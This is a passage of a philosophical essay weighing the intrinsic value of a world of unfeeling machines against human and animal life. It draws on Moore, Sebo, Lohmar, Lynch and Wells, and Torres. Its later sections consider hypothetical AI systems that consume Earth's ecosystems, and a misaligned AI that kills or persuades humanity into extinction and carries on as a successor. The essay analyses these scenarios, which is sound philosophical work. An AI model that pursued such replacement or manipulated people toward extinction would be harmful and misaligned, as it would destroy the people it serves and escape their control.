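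When Moore compared his two unseen worlds, he claimed only that the beautiful one was better. In *The Ideal*, he still thought that unseen beauty had some intrinsic value, but he agreed with Sidgwick that this value was "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. He wrote that affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know or can imagine.

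Moore also did not think a landscape's own value was large enough to explain why he preferred admiring real beauty to admiring imaginary beauty. He gave more weight to the admirer's true belief that the landscape was real. So even when a mountain's existence matters, most of its importance depends on somebody's state of mind.

The machine world contains neither affection nor enjoyment, so on Moore's view even the most beautiful machine world would be worth next to nothing compared with a world of people who love each other and listen to music. He also wrote that people can be justified in performing a duty only for the sake of such goods. Taken literally, this contradicts his earlier claim that people would have a duty to make an unseen world more beautiful if they could achieve nothing better. Perhaps he was thinking only of the choices people really face, in which something better is nearly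 always possible.

Other writers give such value much more weight. The Routleys called Moore's account chauvinistic and thought that beautiful worlds without conscious beings help to show that "beauty is what counts". Næss went further, proposing that everything in the ecosphere has equal intrinsic worth in principle (Lynch and Wells 1998, *Non-Anthropocentrism?*). If self-repairing factories also had this worth, and if worth added up, a planet with enough of them could be worth as much as ours.

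Estimates of the value of unseen things range from almost nothing to as much as a person. We can't use the last man case to decide which estimate is right, because both Næss and Moore, given his views in 1903, could condemn the last man.

### When small values add up

Even if Moore's low estimate is right, a machine world could still have a lot of value, because many negligible amounts can add up to a large one. A penny is negligible when you buy a house, but a hundred million pennies make a million pounds.

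In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) considers utilitarians who want as much pleasure and as little pain in the world as possible. Other things being equal, they should prefer a huge population of ants to a small population of humans if the ants would feel more pleasure in total. Sebo calls a further problem "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger offers so large a reward that even a minuscule chance of receiving it seems to make handing over your wallet worthwhile. In Pascal's bugging, each microbe may have only a minuscule chance of feeling anything, and may feel very little if it does, but with enough microbes the expected total could exceed that of all humans. The same could be true of small AI systems.

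The small probability in Sebo's argument is the chance that a microbe or a program is sentient. In the machine world that chance is zero by stipulation, but someone can still be uncertain about the moral question of whether processes that nobody feels have value. A woman might, for example, think they probably have none but not be sure. The figures below are invented, and one unit is the value of one good human life.

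| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Value lost if people and animals disappear, including future generations | 10¹³ units |
| Chance that machine processes matter although they feel nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| Value of each process if they do matter | 1 millionth of a unit |
| Number of processes the machines ever run | 10²⁴ |

The last figure is less far-fetched than it looks. A billion computers, each running a million day-long processes at a time, would reach it in about 2.7 million years.

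Multiplying the last three figures together gives the machines an expected value of 10¹⁵ units. This is a hundred times the value lost, even though the woman is 99.9 percent sure that the machines are worthless. If she lowered the chance that they have value to one in a billion, the value lost would exceed their expected value, but running ten thousand times as many processes would make the two equal. On the original figures, a single computer running for a thousand days has the same expected value as a whole human life.

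There are several reasons to distrust this calculation. It depends on how we count processes, and an engineer might double the count by splitting each program in two without changing what the computer does. It also assumes that the same unit can measure value under a theory on which only experience matters and one on which machine processes matter. Finally, the woman has considered only the chance that the processes are good. If she thought they were equally likely to be bad, and to the same degree, perhaps because many of their goals go unmet, the two possibilities would cancel out.

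The calculation doesn't show that people have to disappear, either. If machines can run alongside people, the best outcome on these figures includes both. Replacing people is better only where people and machines compete for the same land or energy. But if running one computer for three years is worth more than a person's life, people and machines will compete over almost everything.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept such conclusions in theory, though they may be able to avoid some of them in practice. He expects human bias to make these conclusions seem implausible even if they are correct. This warning is fair for ants, which may well feel something, but less persuasive for the machine world, where it is unclear whether there is any being to be biased against.

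### A cap on unfelt value, or priority for sentient beings

One way to block the calculation is to limit the total value that things without experience can have. Suppose the limit is 10¹⁰ units, however many machines there are. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machines matter, their expected value is at most 10⁷ units, and the loss of people and animals is a million times greater.

The problem with a cap is that nothing above it matters. If wild planets elsewhere contain enough plants to reach the cap, the last man could burn every forest on Earth without making the universe any worse. It is hard to believe that the importance of the Amazon depends on how many plants there are in another galaxy. We could instead let each extra plant or machine add slightly less value than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit without reaching it. Burning the Amazon would then always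 be a loss, but if the universe contained enough other plants, the loss would be tiny.

Ecocentrists have a more natural version of the cap, because many of them value diversity rather than numbers. For them, the millionth copy of a program might add almost nothing, like one more patch of the alga that has taken over the Earth. This limits the value of a planet of identical processes, but not the value of an extremely varied machine world.

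Another way to block the calculation is to give sentient beings priority, so that no quantity of unfelt value can outweigh any significant good in their lives. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, considers a similar principle about humans and animals whose lives can contain only a little welfare. Many people think we should save one human life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. A possible explanation is that a benefit never counts against a vastly larger one. If so, no number of shrimps could outweigh a human being.

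Lohmar rejects this principle because of what it implies about creatures with much more welfare than we have. If we could benefit one such being a million times as much as any human, the principle implies that we should help it rather than save a billion people, although the people would gain a thousand times as much in total. Few of us would accept this. Lohmar concludes that small benefits to enough animals can sometimes outweigh even a human life.

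A sentientist can avoid this objection by basing priority on a difference in kind rather than size. Humans, shrimps and Lohmar's imaginary being can all feel, so none has absolute priority over the others, but all have priority over machines that feel nothing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that humans have just passed a threshold that puts us above every other animal, while denying that an AI could pass a higher one. A threshold at sentience is less suspicious because mice and probably many other creatures pass it too.

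But this priority conflicts with Routley's judgement about the last people, at least if the wild animals have already died out. It implies that the last people would do nothing wrong by turning every remaining forest into a plantation, because food and peace of mind are significant goods for them. Uncertainty is also a problem, because almost anything we do has some slight chance of affecting a sentient being's life. If even the slightest chance takes priority, the value of plants or machines will never decide a real choice. Otherwise, we need to know how large the chance has to be.

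### Whether nature could be worth a human life

Lynch and Wells think that the value of nature should never be weighed against human lives. They imagine someone on a jungle trail who sees a large animal attacking a human being. She is an excellent shot, and she kills the animal. She might regret it, especially if the animal was rare, but Lynch and Wells think that she did the right thing and that it would have been wrong even to stop and wonder which to save.

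Lynch and Wells argue that Næss's view does not support this verdict. Næss allowed people to interfere destructively with other forms of life only to satisfy vital needs, and the walker's own vital needs are not at stake. If the human and the animal have equal worth, she might as well do nothing. She might even have a reason to shoot the human, since there are billions of humans and few large predators. Lynch and Wells call this attitude "ecopathy". They think Næss's principles permit it, though they do not accuse him of intending it.

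Some ecologists avoid giving all organisms equal worth by ranking them by how rich their experiences can be. Lynch and Wells object that this ranking might favour a healthy wolf over a severely disabled person. In their view, the walker needs no better reason for helping the victim than that the victim is human, just as a man needs no better reason for helping a woman than that she is his sister. They therefore reject the Routleys' demand for some further feature that justifies special concern for human beings.

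The jungle case is a serious problem for anyone who takes equal worth literally, but Attfield, Varner and other biocentrists who think some lives count for more than others can also accept shooting the animal. We also can't learn much from the case about value without experience, because the animal is presumably sentient. A better test would be a woman trapped under the last tree of its species, whom we can free only by cutting up the tree. Hardly anyone would hesitate to do so. But some of the same people might hesitate if we could save her only by sterilizing an entire planet of moss and ferns. Anyone who does hesitate doesn't believe that sentient beings have absolute priority.

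Lynch and Wells think the value of wild nature is aesthetic rather than moral. It merits quiet attention and gives people a reason to protect what they admire. It can justify banning four-wheel drivers from a new national park, but human survival outweighs it. They offer no formula for the cases in between. If a machine civilization has this kind of value, that could justify asking people to put up with some inconvenience to preserve the machines, but it could not justify letting anyone die for them.

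The comparison with a sister is about what people should do, not which outcome is better. A man who saves his sister instead of a stranger need not think the world is better with her in it than with the stranger. Similarly, even if an impartial comparison of expected values favoured the machines, humans could have a good reason to resist being replaced that the comparison leaves out.

### Machines that do what the last people did

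If AI systems replaced humanity, they would probably also replace much of wild nature. Suppose they outlive us and need more and more energy and materials. They cover the grasslands with solar panels, quarry the forests and use the seas for cooling, until no organisms survive. Routley condemned the last people because they had "simplified and largely destroyed all the natural ecosystems", and that reason would also apply to these machines.

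The machines seem to have a weaker excuse than the last people would for using up the land. If the people leave it alone, some of them may go hungry, whereas a machine that runs out of power doesn't suffer. If feeding people is not a good enough reason to plough up the last meadow, powering unfeeling machines can hardly be one. We may not be able to blame the machines if they are not moral agents, but we could still blame the people who built them and let them spread.

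A defender of the machines can point out that the last people's gains disappear when they die, leaving a ruined planet, while the machines could leave a civilization that lasts for millions of years and, we are now supposing, has intrinsic value. The last people case weighs wild nature only against short-lived human benefits, so it does not settle how nature compares with such a civilization.

Even so, to justify converting the Earth, the defender must show that the machines would be worth more than the forests and seas they replaced, not just more than rock. This difficulty would largely disappear if the machines stayed on a planet like Mercury, which has no ecosystems to destroy. Someone who values both forests and machines for their own sake therefore has a good reason to keep the machines off the Earth, or at least to limit how much of it they use.

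### Extinction by a misaligned AI

Many AI researchers worry that a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, could kill everyone and carry on as a successor we did not choose. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks why this would be bad. Almost everyone agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be terrible. To explain the remaining disagreement, Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and describes three main views.

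On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. If an AI murdered eight billion people, that would be the worst catastrophe possible. But if it persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and humanity died out peacefully over the next 120 years, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. An equivalence theorist could consistently think that the surviving machines have value, but that value would be a separate good and would not reduce the harm to the people the AI had killed.

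Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because it prevents good things that would otherwise have happened. On these views, even the peaceful extinction would be a disaster. Sidgwick, for example, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". How far machines could make up for the loss depends on what is lost. Machines that feel nothing could not replace any of the happiness of future people, but they might complete unfinished work in science, although nobody would ever experience understanding the results.

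Some further-loss theorists would not call this outcome human extinction. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the AI that killed us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count only descendants with at least comparable moral status, so for them, whether this is extinction depends on whether machines without experiences have such status. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would be extinct even if machines could do everything we can, partly because of the kinship we feel with other humans. She also infers that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humanity to go extinct. This doesn't follow from a definition, because whether we call the machines human doesn't change how good their world is.

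Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but most condemn killing people to bring this about. Torres mentions one exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for exterminating humanity with engineered diseases for the sake of the biosphere. Pessimists who want an end to human suffering might be satisfied with the machine world, but they would be equally satisfied with bare rock. Environmental pro-extinctionists want other living things to flourish without us, and the machine world has none. Torres therefore says most pro-extinctionists would welcome an AI that persuaded us to die out, especially if it otherwise had little effect on the environment.

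The machine world also involves a greater loss than human extinction alone. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals. In the machine world, animals are gone too, so its value would have to make up for the loss of all sentient life.

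Mogensen describes several reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that future generations could contain an enormous number of flourishing lives. Another is that good values should govern the future. People who care mainly about the second reason might accept descendants who were very unlike us, as long as they had become so for the right reasons. But Mogensen has little confidence in the values of a successor species that took over at our expense.

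A third reason is that humanity already exists and is valuable, and we should conserve valuable things. Many people condemn the last man for a similar reason, and on that view he could not make up for destroying a forest by planting a better one in its place. By the same reasoning, even a machine civilization more valuable than ours would not make it acceptable to destroy the people and animals already here.
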